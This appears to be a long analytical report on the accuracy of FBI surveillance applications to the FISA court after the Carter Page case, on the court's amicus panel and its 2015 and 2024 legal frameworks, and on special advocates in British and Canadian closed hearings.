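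The department's approach has some merit. It found errors in 64 (2.4 percent) of the about 2,651 statements of fact in the first 14 applications it rechecked. Across all 29 applications, 38 of the errors were typographical, such as quoting a target as saying "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready," and another 42 were wrong dates. Few judges would change a decision over mistakes like the misquotation. One field office complained that the FBI was focusing on "picture perfect Woods binders" at the expense of getting the important facts right.

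The four material errors were more troubling. One application said that a target had expressed support for an organization, but left out evidence that the target had done so to provoke the police. Another said that a target supported a particular group, when the file showed support for a cause. A third gave a misleadingly recent date for a target's use of a bank account. The fourth error was leaving out a required statement about an informant's reliability.

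Some of the errors the department classed as immaterial also look serious. One application stated that the target had returned from the country whose spying worried the FBI, but according to the file, the target had returned from a country on another continent. The rest of that application may have been strong enough to make the trip unimportant, but a judge might well have wanted to know where the target had really been.

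The lawyers who made these judgments were assessing applications that their own office had filed. FBI staff were more lenient still. In 30 cases they told the auditors that something was not an error, but the department's lawyers later reported it to the court as one. One of those was a material omission that the field office had dismissed as "subjective." Their leniency mattered because the department's lawyers often depended on field offices to tell them about possible errors. None of the roughly 390 problems in the earlier reviews had been classed as material, but about 250 came from FBI reviews whose results the department's lawyers had never formally received.

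DOJ OIG also criticized how the FBI and the department described the results in public. In July 2020, the FBI said there were about 201 immaterial errors, including misspelled words and slightly wrong dates, but did not mention that 124 were of other kinds. The department replied that the court had ordered it to assess materiality, and that reporting its findings did not mean it tolerated errors. That is a fair defense of separating material from immaterial errors, but not of choosing the most harmless examples.

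The larger problem is that neither count is a good measure of the kind of failure that occurred in the Page case. The auditors did not look for missing information. The FBI's recheck found some omissions, including two of the four material errors, but its purpose was to find support for statements already in the applications. If an agent had left out a recorded denial like Page's, reviewers could have traced every sentence to a document without finding it. The figure of four material errors in 29 applications is therefore reassuring mainly about the accuracy of the facts that agents included.

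### The court's orders and later reforms

The court responded quickly to the report on the Page applications, ordering the government on December 17, 2019, to explain under oath how it would ensure that future applications were accurate and complete. The government listed twelve changes to its handling of surveillance applications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing An Amicus Curiae* (2020), dated January 10, appointed an outside lawyer, David Kris, to assess the changes. Kris had previously headed the Justice Department's National Security Division.

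Kris reported within a week that the changes were not enough. In response to his recommendations, the government agreed that field office agents who know the case should swear to applications instead of a headquarters official, and that the FBI's leaders should talk more consistently about following the rules. Kris's job was to assess the government's plans, and he did not audit other applications. In March 2020, Boasberg acknowledged the improvements and ordered the government to provide more information on its procedures, training and oversight.

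The court continued to depend on what the government chose to report. It had asked for updates on the search for missing Woods files, and in November 2020 the department told it that the FBI had accounted for all of the roughly 7,146 files. But the FBI counted a file as "accounted for" even if a field office had just assembled it to replace a missing one, and the updates did not say how often this had happened. DOJ OIG concluded that the court could not tell from the updates how poorly the FBI had followed its own procedures.

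The FBI and the department introduced most of their reforms by July 2021:

- Field agents began swearing to applications.
- Agents had to keep Woods files electronically where possible, with a separate file for each application and renewal.
- Supervisors had to check every factual statement against its supporting document, and to attest that the FBI had given the department's lawyers any information that might cast doubt on the application.
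- The department planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would review.
- The department's lawyers began "completeness reviews," in which they look for material information that an application left out.

Congress put some of these ideas into law in a 2024 act that added certification and disclosure duties. The act also addressed a problem in the Page case by requiring any application that uses information a political organization produced or paid for to name the organization and explain how the government corroborated the information.

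Electronic files and closer supervision should reduce wrong dates and missing documents, but they will do less to prevent omissions. An attestation helps if an agent would otherwise have been careless, and it makes deliberate concealment riskier. It is less useful when agents do not realize that a fact matters, which was one explanation agents gave in the Page case.

Completeness reviews are more promising because someone other than the agent considers what is missing. The department reported eight such reviews, covering 42 applications, in the six months to February 2021. Officials said the reviews took a lot of time but had already proved useful. However, the government's own lawyers conducted them, and they covered only a sample of applications. The inspector general had also suggested that someone independent of the investigation verify the Woods file before the government submits an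 application. In September 2021 the FBI was still considering how to do this.

All 29 applications in the audit predate the reforms, so its findings cannot show whether the reforms worked.

### Who found the errors

The inspector general, not the judges who approved the Page applications, discovered the errors in them, more than two years after the last renewal. That review had an obvious political cause. Chin argues that the errors would probably never have come to light without the public furor over the FBI's investigation of the Trump campaign. The audit of the 29 applications followed from the review, so it had the same origin. Most people under surveillance are not connected to a presidential candidate, and there is no comparable pressure to reopen their cases.

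The Page applications omitted facts that would have weakened them. Better questions might not have revealed those facts, so it would be unfair to call the judges careless. In September 2016, the Justice Department lawyer drafting the first application asked the case agent whether Page had a current or past relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that the relationship was "dated" and fell outside the relevant period, although information the FBI had received the previous month showed otherwise. A judge who asked the same question at a hearing would probably have got the same answer. When the FBI supervisor asked again in 2017, the supervisor received the altered email.

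Questions worked better when they concerned something the government's lawyers could see. Stuart Evans, a senior Justice Department official, kept asking whether Steele's work had political backing. As a result, the first application included a footnote saying that the person who hired Steele was probably looking for information to discredit Trump's campaign. The judge therefore had some warning about the motive for the research, but no warning that Steele doubted one of the main sources.

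Margulies (2021), in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, traces the problem to the relationship between the FBI and the Justice Department. The FBI knows more about each case than the lawyers who are supposed to supervise it, and for decades it has used that advantage to get its way. Margulies argues that judges can encourage the two to challenge each other but cannot compensate when they don't. He proposes a fresh review of applications by senior officials, machine learning checks on drafts, and a public advocate at the court. Any such check would need access to the underlying case file, since a reviewer who saw only the draft would lack the same information as the judge.

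The judges were more effective once someone else had identified problems for them to pursue. The department reported 209 errors in the 29 applications, including 162 found through concerns the auditors had raised. The FBI discovered the other 47 when it rechecked the applications after the court's order.

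## The amicus panel created in 2015

In June 2015, Congress created a standing panel of outside lawyers and experts, or amici, whom the surveillance court's judges could appoint to advise them. The panel, established by Section 401 of the USA FREEDOM Act, was a response to the telephone-records program, which judges had renewed for seven years without hearing from an opponent. Congress meant the panel mainly for difficult questions of law, not for checking facts, and the errors in the Carter Page applications did not become public until four years later.

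### What the 2015 act provided

The presiding judges of the surveillance court and the Court of Review jointly choose at least five people for the panel. Members must be eligible for a security clearance and have expertise in privacy, intelligence collection, communications technology or another field useful to the courts. They serve part-time and join a case only when a judge appoints them to it.

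Under the act, a judge "shall" appoint an amicus if, in the court's opinion, an application involves "a novel or significant interpretation of the law," unless the judge issues a finding that an appointment is "not appropriate." In any other matter, the judge may appoint an amicus. The House Judiciary Committee explained that the mandatory rule would cover settled law applied to new technology, but not routine applications that depend on their facts. Chin points out that the rule would therefore not have applied to the Page applications.

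The judge has to decide whether a question is novel or significant before any outsider has seen the case. That should work when the government or the court's own lawyers point out the question, but it is less reliable when nobody has noticed a problem. The judge who approved the telephone-records program in 2006 without a written opinion might not have thought the legal question important enough to appoint an amicus.

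The judge also controls what an amicus can see. Under the U.S. Code, amici have access to the applications, past rulings and other materials that the court considers relevant to their duties. They may consult other panel members only if the court considers that relevant to their duties. The government can withhold privileged information, and the judge can talk to the government without the amicus present.

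An amicus does not represent a client. The 2015 act required amici to offer, "as appropriate," arguments that protect privacy and civil liberties, technical information, or anything else relevant to the issue, so an amicus could conclude that the government was right. Because amici are not parties, they cannot appeal if the judge rejects their arguments. The case then goes further only if the judge decides to send a question of law to the Court of Review.

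### The stronger proposals that Congress rejected

*Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (Patel and Koreh, 2022) describes the bills and other proposals that followed the Snowden leak. The most ambitious would have set up an independent office under a special advocate to oppose the government. Different versions would have let the advocate join ongoing cases, demand some information from the government, ask the court to reconsider old orders and appeal new ones. The original House version of the USA FREEDOM Act would also have sent the advocate every surveillance application.

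These proposals met constitutional and practical objections. The Congressional Research Service warned in March 2014 that a public advocate might lack the personal stake in the outcome that the Constitution generally requires for an appeal. John Bates, a former presiding judge of the surveillance court who was then running the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, raised the practical objections. Like Griffin Bell in the 1970s, he warned that officials would tell the court less if an opponent was listening and that proceedings would slow down. He particularly opposed any rule that forced judges to appoint advocates.

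Bates wrote on behalf of the judiciary, but Alex Kozinski, then chief judge of the federal appeals court for the western states, told Congress that the letters did not officially represent the judiciary and that he had serious doubts about their contents.

By mid-2014, the House had replaced the advocate with amici, and the 2015 act followed the House's approach. Judges had always been able to accept advice from outsiders but had rarely done so. Patel and Koreh found only two amicus briefs between 1979 and the Snowden leak, both in the 2002 appeal, and seven more in the two years before the act passed. In practice, the panel mainly gave judges a list of people who already had clearances.

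### How often judges appoint an amicus

The courts must publish the number of appointments each year. The table combines Chin's figures from the annual reports for 2015 to 2020 with those that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts published for 2024. The last column counts applications that the government dropped or changed after learning that the court was considering an amicus.

| Year | Applications received | Amicus appointments | Applications dropped or changed |
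|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,010 | 4 | Not reported |
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1 | Not reported |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 9 | 1 |
| 2019 | 1,010 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 579 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 352 | 7 | 0 |

There were fewer cases with an amicus than appointments, because the courts count each person separately even when several work on the same matter. Some matters, such as Section 702 reviews, are not among the applications in the second column, so dividing one column by the other gives only a rough rate. Still, in the first six years there were 19 appointments and about 7,300 applications.

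Most applications are routine, so a low appointment rate is not in itself a failure. The yearly Section 702 reviews are more revealing because they clearly raised important legal questions. Chin found that the court appointed amici for the 2015 and 2018 reviews but not for those of 2016, 2017 or 2019, and did not explain the difference.

In June 2015, two weeks after the USA FREEDOM Act became law, Judge Dennis Saylor explained why he would not appoint an amicus in a case that required him to interpret part of the act. He accepted that the question was "undoubtedly" significant and probably novel, but he thought the answer was obvious and reasoned that an appointment is not appropriate when a question has only one reasonable answer. He suggested in a footnote that cost or delay might also justify not appointing one.

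Some legal questions are easy, and the act lets judges decline. But Saylor's test poorly suits a court that hears only one side, because a question is more likely to seem to have only one reasonable answer if nobody has argued for another. One amicus told Chin that this reading was "probably not what Congress had in mind."

The last column of the table may show an effect that the appointments alone do not. Seven times between 2017 and 2020, the government withdrew an application or removed the legal question from it rather than proceed when the court was likely to appoint an amicus. The prospect of an opponent may have discouraged weak legal arguments. But an amicus whom Chin interviewed suggested other explanations, including that the government did not want to reveal information to an outsider or had found another way to get what it needed. If the government was protecting information,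 those cases would partly support Bates's warning.

### Who serves on the panel

Three of the five original members were former Justice Department lawyers. According to one amicus, the 180-day deadline for setting up the panel left few candidates who had high-level clearances and FISA experience but were no longer in government. John Cline was the only original member with significant experience defending people in criminal cases involving FISA. He resigned in December 2017, having received no cases, and wrote that he did not want to give the impression that he was taking part in the court's work.

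The list has since grown to ten people, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*. Most are lawyers, but four work in technology or computer security and can help in cases that a lawyer might struggle to follow alone. In March 2020, for example, the court ruled on surveillance of foreigners after appointing both David Kris, the lawyer who had just assessed the FBI's reforms, and Ben Johnson, the co-founder of a security company.

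### What happened when an amicus argued

Declassified rulings show how amici fared in two reviews of FBI searches for information about Americans in communications collected under Section 702. The agencies target foreigners, many of whom communicate with Americans, and an FBI agent could search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant, including in an ordinary criminal investigation.

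Amy Jeffress, a former national security prosecutor, was the amicus in the 2015 review. She argued that the FBI's rules gave Americans too little protection to satisfy the statute or the Fourth Amendment. She suggested that agents should have to justify each search about an American in writing. Judge Thomas Hogan rejected the argument and approved the rules in November 2015, but he ordered the government to report whenever agents reviewed information about an American found through a search not meant to find foreign intelligence.

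The court had approved an earlier version of the FBI's rules in 2011, and part of the argument was that the 2015 version was different. Jeffress could not get a copy of the 2011 rules and so, as the brief acknowledged, could not know whether the wording had changed. The government's lawyers could compare the two versions, and a judge would naturally give more weight to the side that could do so.

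The amici had more success in the 2018 review. That January, Congress had required agencies to keep a record of each search term that referred to an American. The FBI kept records of its searches but did not mark which ones concerned Americans. The amici argued that this broke the new law, and in October Judge James Boasberg agreed. By then the government had reported large numbers of improper searches. Boasberg also found that the FBI's rules, as agents applied them, violated the Fourth Amendment, and he favored the amici's proposal that agents write down their reasons before reading the results of a search about an American.

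The government appealed. In July 2019, the Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping and left the constitutional question undecided. The FBI then changed its rules to identify searches about Americans and to require written reasons before agents read the contents of the results. In December 2019, before agents had had much time to adopt the new rules, the court again reported "widespread violations."

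In 2015 a judge declined to require written justifications, but four years later the FBI had to adopt a version of them. The amici's arguments changed much less than the evidence did. The risk of improper searches was largely theoretical in 2015, but by 2018 many examples had been documented. The amici could also point to a specific rule in the new record-keeping law that the FBI had broken.

Kris's work on the FBI's accuracy problems in 2020 followed a similar pattern. Boasberg appointed Kris under the court's general power because the matter involved no novel legal question. Besides the reforms the government adopted after his report, Kris recommended that reviewers choose applications unpredictably, so every agent would know any case might be reviewed. Boasberg agreed that random selection would make the reviews more valuable. But the inspector general had already established that the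 FBI had made serious errors, so Kris did not have to prove it.

Patel and Koreh reach much the same conclusion from a wider group of rulings, calling the panel's record "mixed at best." Judges mostly rejected amici's legal arguments, which often relied on decisions by ordinary federal courts. The judges forced the government to make changes only when overwhelming evidence showed that it had broken the rules, and most of those changes were modest procedural requirements.

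Patel works at the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance. The public record is also incomplete. Amici are known to have filed briefs in 13 cases under the act during the period of the study, but the government had released the briefs from only six. Some of the rejected arguments may have been wrong, so a high rate of rejection does not prove that amici were useless. The judge also has to address any objection an amicus raises, often in an opinion that the public can later read.

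Crediting amici with every change the court makes would be just as unsafe, because the court has also changed Section 702 submissions in years without an amicus.

### What the insiders told Chin

Chin tried to fill the gaps in the public record by interviewing people who had taken part in the court's work. He contacted all seven lawyers who had served on the panel and others whom judges had appointed in particular cases. Six current and former amici agreed to talk, most of them anonymously. He also interviewed two former judges, one from each FISA court, and three former senior government lawyers. Jim Baker and Andrew Weissmann had each been general counsel of the FBI, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

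The interviews showed that amici had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence, but that they appeared to have had only a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties. The interviews also showed that the panel's structure limited what small reforms could achieve, so Chin proposed a permanent opponent for the government instead.

The amici said in interviews that at first they had no office of their own. Jeffress had to read classified papers in a conference room at the Justice Department, the opposing side in the case, and could not use the room after five in the afternoon or on weekends. By the time of the interviews, amici had a secure suite in the federal courthouse, open at all hours. But they still had no cleared staff to help with research or even proofreading, while the government's lawyers worked on these cases full-time and knew what earlier judges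 had decided.

The main complaint was still limited access to information. Two amici called access the part of the system most in need of reform, and two confirmed that the court had at least once refused to let an amicus consult another panel member. The amici wanted to see all the court's past decisions and to talk to each other without asking permission. They already had high-level clearances, so it is hard to see why another panel member would have been a greater security risk than the amicus on the case.

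The amici also disagreed about what their job was. Two thought they should argue for the public's privacy and civil liberties. Two others thought they should give the judge their own independent view, and one of them compared the role to a law clerk's. Another tried to combine the two. An amicus who acts like a law clerk may repeat the work of the court's own legal advisers, and the judge may then believe that the court has heard the other side when nobody has argued it.

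Opinion was again divided on whether amici could help with individual applications. Four amici, including Kris in remarks on a podcast, doubted that an outsider could find false statements or missing facts. Cline explained that an amicus doesn't know the underlying facts and has no investigators. Three others thought an experienced litigator could still find weak points and tell the judge where to ask for more. Both views are plausible, since the Page applications contained weak claims as well as hidden omissions.

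Interviews like these are good evidence of things the speakers saw, such as when the conference room closed or which documents they could not get. They are weaker evidence of the panel's influence. Amici generally believed that judges found their work helpful, but a judge may thank an amicus whose work did not change the ruling. The people Chin interviewed could not discuss classified details. They had all either worked in the system or helped to run it, and none could speak for the people under surveillance.

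The finding about delay also needs care. Baker saw no harm to intelligence operations, which he credited to the "limited" and "judicious" use of amici. But he left his post as the FBI's general counsel in 2017, and the courts had made only five amicus appointments by the end of that year. His experience shows that an occasional amicus does little harm, but it doesn't show what would happen if one took part in hundreds of applications.

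The evidence is better for the yearly program reviews. In 2015 the government told the court that it could allow another 60 to 90 days for an amicus without endangering national security. Baker also did not object to requiring an amicus in every Section 702 review, since the process already took so long.

### The 2024 amendments

When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it required the court to appoint an amicus for each Section 702 review unless the court finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. The court made no such finding in 2024.

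The same act restricted what amici can do. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, criticized the act before the Senate Judiciary Committee, arguing that it had limited the issues amici may address and tilted their selection toward former government personnel (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026).

The text supports the criticism that the law restricts which issues an amicus can raise. An amicus must now "be limited to addressing the specific issues identified by the court." The 2015 act contained no such limit, and two amici had told Chin that they felt free to raise other problems they noticed. A judge can soften the rule by defining the issues broadly. But an outsider is most useful for noticing issues that the judge and the government have both missed, and the judge cannot identify those in advance.

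Congress also added the words "of United States persons" to the duty to argue for privacy and civil liberties, which seems to exclude the foreigners whom Section 702 targets. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because amici can still offer any other legal argument relevant to the issue the court has given them.

Goitein's point about former officials is harder to confirm from the statute, which does not mention them. For the new Section 702 appointments, the court must choose, as far as practicable, someone with expertise in both privacy and intelligence collection. People usually learn about intelligence collection by working for the government, so the rule probably favors former officials. It would count against a lawyer like Cline, whose experience was in criminal defense. But the court tended to appoint former officials long before 2024, and a background in government does not always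 make someone sympathetic to the government. Marc Zwillinger, one of the five people appointed in 2024, was once a Justice Department lawyer and later represented Yahoo in its challenge to surveillance directives.

The act also requires the court to rule within 60 days of receiving the government's submission when it appoints an amicus in a Section 702 review, unless a judge finds extraordinary circumstances. If the judge appoints the amicus three weeks into the review, less than six weeks remain for the amicus to read the papers and write a brief, the government to answer, and the judge to decide. The limit on issues makes the deadline easier to meet, but in 2015 the government considered a longer delay acceptable.

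For individual applications, Congress relied on lawyers designated by the court rather than on amici, and required those lawyers to write an analysis when the target is an American. The act also gave congressional leaders and the senior members of certain committees the right to attend the court's hearings or send staff. These observers may make everyone more careful, but they have no right to argue.

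### The case for a limited role

Defenders of the current arrangement generally argue that amici should appear rarely and that the judge should decide when. One former surveillance court judge told Chin that amici would be "completely unnecessary in the vast majority" of cases, because those cases only require the judge to compare the government's facts with a familiar legal standard.

Litt argued that in individual applications, an amicus who sees only the application can add little, while one who sees the FBI's whole investigative file would have access that no outsider has ever had. Baker thought that adding amici to ordinary applications would slow them down too much, and that the FBI and the Justice Department should be responsible for getting the facts right. The omissions in the Page applications support Litt's reasoning but give less support to Baker's, because the department's own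 checks had failed.

Another argument is that the court's legal advisers already challenge the government as an opponent would. Steven Bradbury, a senior Justice Department lawyer under George W. Bush, told Congress in 2014 that the advisers' job was to second-guess the government. They know the court's earlier rulings better than a part-time amicus could. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found that they do not contest the government's arguments the way an opposing party does. One amicus described their review as repetitive, with the same people using the same forms.

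The defenders' case is strongest for routine applications, which are numerous, urgent and mostly about facts. It is much weaker for reviews of whole programs, which happen only a few times a year and mostly raise legal questions. During those reviews, the agencies can usually continue under existing approvals while the judge considers the arguments.

### Attempts to strengthen the panel

After the inspector general's report on the Page applications, Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, proposed expanding the amici's role. The Senate passed their amendment by a large majority in May 2020 as part of a bill to renew some expiring surveillance powers. The bill died in the House after President Trump threatened to veto it.

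The amendment would have added several kinds of cases in which judges should appoint an amicus. They included new surveillance programs and technologies, cases involving an American's political or religious activities protected by the First Amendment, and "sensitive investigative matters." The FBI uses the last term for investigations of politicians, candidates, religious groups and journalists, among others. The surveillance of a presidential campaign adviser would very probably have qualified.

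| | 2015 act | Lee-Leahy amendment (not enacted) | Law since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly Section 702 reviews | No specific rule | Appoint an amicus unless not appropriate | Appoint an amicus unless not appropriate or likely to cause undue delay |
| Issues an amicus may raise | No stated limit | Any novel or significant privacy or civil liberties issue | Only issues the court identifies |
| Access to past rulings | Those the court considers relevant | All, without redactions | Those the court considers relevant |
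| Review by a higher court | Amicus cannot ask for it | Amicus could ask for it | Amicus cannot ask for it |

Chin thought the amendment contained useful reforms but would have changed less than its supporters hoped. Judges could still have declined to appoint an amicus by finding the appointment inappropriate, and they would probably have done so often in cases about facts. Amici could have asked to see the documents behind each factual statement in an application, which would have helped catch unsupported claims but not most omissions.

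Other proposals in 2020 would have removed the judge's control. Bills by Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden would have let amici see everything filed with the court and raise any issue at any time. Weissmann suggested sending every application to an amicus and the court at the same time, except in emergencies. These plans would have let amici find problems that a judge had not noticed. But the panel's members had other full-time jobs, and the court received more than a thousand applications in most years. Baker said amici would have to become full-time government employees to handle the work.

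The 2024 act adopted the proposal for an amicus in Section 702 reviews but left out the others. In her January 2026 testimony, Goitein urged Congress to strengthen the amici's role in any bill to renew Section 702. Congress instead let the program lapse in June. Unless lawmakers revive it, the government will have no new yearly rules to submit, so the requirement to appoint an amicus to examine them will not apply.

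## Special advocates and lawyers cleared to see secret evidence

The surveillance court's amici advise the judge, so nobody at a hearing speaks for the target. Some other courts that rely on secret evidence let a lawyer argue for the person it concerns. In Britain and Canada, this is usually a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who represents the interests of a person shut out of a secret hearing but is not that person's own lawyer. American courts more often use cleared counsel, which means that the party's own lawyers see the secret material on condition that they do not pass it on. Congress rejected a permanent public advocate for the surveillance court, an office that would have opposed the government in case after case without representing any particular target.

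| | Special advocate | Party's own cleared counsel | Permanent public advocate (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the lawyer serves | The excluded person's interests | The client | The public's interest in privacy and civil liberties |
| What the lawyer sees | The secret evidence in one case | The secret evidence released in one case | All applications and rulings |
| Contact with the person affected | Free before reading the secret file, then only with permission | Continues, but not about the secrets | None, because the target does not know |
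| Appeals | The excluded person can appeal, but may not know the secret grounds for doing so | The client can appeal, and the lawyer knows the secret grounds | The office could appeal in its own name, if the Constitution allows it |

### How a British closed hearing works

Britain took the idea of special advocates from Canada. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain, praised a Canadian procedure in which a security-cleared lawyer questioned the government's witnesses while the person concerned was out of the room. Britain adopted the procedure for deportation cases involving national security and later for restrictions on terrorism suspects.

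In ordinary lawsuits, the government could protect secrets only through public interest immunity, which removes the secret evidence from the case so that neither side can use it. Ministers complained that they had to pay people who accused the intelligence agencies of mistreatment, because the documents that might have answered the claims were secret. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that judges could not hold closed hearings in such cases unless Parliament allowed it, and Parliament did so in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a former High Court judge, reviewed the act's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). A case under the act proceeds as follows:

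1. The government, or another party, asks a judge to declare that the case may include closed hearings. The judge must find that someone would otherwise have to disclose relevant material that would damage national security, and that closed hearings would serve the "fair and effective administration of justice."
2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate. The excluded party almost always chooses which one, according to the High Court's *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026).
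3. The advocate talks freely with the excluded party and that party's ordinary lawyers until the government hands over the secret file.
4. The advocate argues for the release of withheld passages, or of summaries, and the judge settles any disputes. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security, unless the right to a fair trial requires its disclosure.
5. If the judge refuses permission to withhold something, the government can still keep it secret. But the judge can then stop the government from relying on it, or make the government concede the point. Ouseley found no case in which the government had defied a refusal.
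6. At the trial, the advocate questions witnesses and argues in the closed sessions. The judge then writes a public judgment and, where necessary, a secret one.

British courts hold closed hearings far less often than the surveillance court rules on applications. Ouseley counted 54 requests for closed hearings in five years. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists 13 requests and 16 declarations by judges in the year to June 2025, with some declarations made on older requests. Judges can spend months on the disclosure disputes in one of these cases, which a court that decides hundreds of applications a year could not do.

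### The right to know the gist of the case

Terrorism cases tested how much an excluded person must know for a special advocate to be useful. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called AF (No 3), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard appeals from three men under control orders, which severely restricted the liberty of people whom ministers suspected of terrorism. The public case against one of the men, AF, was that he had links with Islamist extremists. He showed that he had innocent links with the people the government named, but the rest of the case was secret. A lower court judge had found that AF's special advocates did everything they reasonably could, but that their efforts were ineffective without his instructions.

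The government argued that a hearing could still be fair if the secret evidence was so strong that no answer could make a difference. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion, rejected this and held that the person must have "sufficient information about the allegations against him to enable him to give effective instructions." In practice, the government must reveal the gist of its case but can withhold the details and sources. A man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him, but if the government alleges only that he has links with extremists, he can do little more than deny it.

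Lord Phillips was following a European ruling from earlier that year, and he had some sympathy with the government. The judge in a control order case had to decide only whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, and Lord Phillips thought the secret evidence would sometimes put that beyond doubt. But he thought judges could not reliably tell those cases from ones in which the person had an innocent explanation. Stephen Sedley, an appeal judge who had dissented in the court below, had written that it was "seductively easy" to think a case unanswerable after hearing only one side.

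Under the rule, the government must abandon a case if it cannot safely reveal even the gist. A judge in one of the lower-court cases expected this to defeat a significant number of control orders.

British courts have limited the rule to cases with severe consequences. In 2011 the Supreme Court did not apply it to a government employee who had failed security vetting, and judges have generally not applied it when the excluded person is the one suing the government. UK Human Rights Blog's *Policing Disclosure* (2026) reports a ruling that the rule did not cover a man whose phone an officer had seized and copied under counterterrorism powers. The judge also refused to create a right to a smaller amount of information. A person in that position can therefore have a special advocate without being told the gist of the secret evidence.

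Companies have also faced closed hearings. In December 2022, the British government used its powers over sensitive investments to order the investment group LetterOne to sell Upp, a small broadband company. The group's owners included Russian businessmen under British sanctions. LetterOne had a special advocate when it challenged the order, according to *National Security Appeal to be heard by the High Court*, a notice from the advocate's chambers, 25 Bedford Row. In November 2024, the judge ruled for the government in one public and one secret judgment. LetterOne then lost an appeal over compensation, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal rejects Letter One's appeal on compensation* (2025).

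### What the official review found

Ouseley concluded that the 2013 act was working as Parliament intended. He thought that without it, almost all the cases would have collapsed or been settled for lack of essential evidence. He found no sign that officials had used national security as a pretext to hide conduct that was merely embarrassing.

Closed hearings have sometimes helped the government's opponents. Campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal in 2019 after the judges considered secret evidence. Without it, the court would have presumed that officials had acted properly, and the campaigners' own lawyer thought they would probably have lost. Public interest immunity would have kept that evidence from the judges.

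Ouseley was well placed to judge how the procedure worked, but he was not a complete outsider. He had presided over closed hearings and had ruled in 2007 that AF received enough protection. The government had also asked him to review how the act operated, not whether Parliament should have passed it.

His review shows that one of the act's main aims, to let ministers fight damages claims in court, was still largely untested. Ouseley's list included no claims that they had defended through a full trial. Many ended in confidential settlements, often after the judge had decided what the government must disclose but before it disclosed anything. In those negotiations, only the government's lawyers know how strong the secret evidence is. Ouseley saw a risk of unfairness and recommended letting special advocates attend mediation, where they could privately challenge how the government was presenting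 its case. The government refused. According to the Law Gazette, it thought their presence neither necessary nor appropriate.

The procedure is also slow. In one Northern Irish claim over wrongful arrest, the police asked for closed hearings in January 2016, and the judge dismissed the claim in a closed judgment in April 2025.

### Complaints from the advocates

In April 2024, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience take new cases. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they were most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. They complained that they lacked adequate support and that the government had not responded to Ouseley's recommendations.

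The government responded the next month, rejecting four of the 20 recommendations. In *Washed-up* (2024), Angus McCullough, who had been a special advocate in AF (No 3), called the response a profound disappointment. He objected that the government had accepted other recommendations without committing to dates or specific steps. The advocates who had refused new cases were still refusing them in July 2024, according to UK Human Rights Blog.

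Some of the British special advocates' complaints resemble those of the surveillance court's amici. The staff of their support office work for the Government Legal Department, which also represents many of the public bodies on the other side. Special advocates have the right to call their own witnesses, but they told Ouseley that this right was "largely illusory." They had used it in only one of the cases he reviewed.

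The advocates' dependence on the government caused a serious dispute in January 2026. Rachel Toney, a special advocate for a man suing the Home Office and other government bodies, had used secret documents from another case to argue for more disclosure. According to Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office*, officials then opened the safe in her office while she was away, took her case notes and deleted files from her laptop.

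Mr Justice Chamberlain ruled on the incident in June. According to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate*, he agreed with the government that advocates should normally use secret documents only in the case for which they received them. An advocate who learns from one case that the government is withholding something in another can ask the court for permission to use the documents. Chamberlain declined to find that the intelligence officers involved had an improper purpose, but he had "serious concerns" about how officials retrieved the papers. He also found no basis for suggestions within the government that Toney had behaved improperly.

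A special advocate can hardly be an effective opponent if the other side can remove the advocate's notes. The incident shows why an advocate's office, storage and support staff should be independent of the government's lawyers, though it does not show that such interference is common.

### Canada's two procedures

Canada was relying on judges alone in some of its most serious cases by the time Britain had copied its idea. Under a "security certificate," the government could detain and deport a noncitizen on secret evidence that only the judge tested on the person's behalf. In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down this procedure. It held that people facing detention or deportation must either know the case against them or have a substantial substitute for that knowledge, and that a conscientious judge was not a sufficient substitute.

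Canada's Parliament responded in 2008 by adding special advocates. They can challenge the government's claims of secrecy and question its witnesses, but after seeing the secret evidence they need the judge's permission to communicate about the case. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the new procedure. Much as British judges had done in *AF (No 3)*, the Court required the government to reveal enough for the person to answer the essential allegations. It also told judges to be generous in allowing advocates to communicate.

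In 2024, Canada extended the approach to court challenges against many other government decisions. A new part of the Canada Evidence Act created "secure administrative review proceedings" for cases where the federal courts review an agency's decision and disclosing some of the evidence would harm national security, national defense or international relations. The judge can hear that evidence in the absence of the person or company bringing the challenge, and can appoint a cleared "special counsel" to protect the challenger's interests. The challenger receives a summary that should give a reasonable idea of the government's case, but the judge can also rely on evidence that the summary does not cover.

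Canada's new procedure is closer to a dispute over a license or a government contract than the surveillance court's procedure is. The challenger already knows about the decision, so the judge has to keep the evidence secret but not the existence of the case.

### American lawyers who see what their clients cannot

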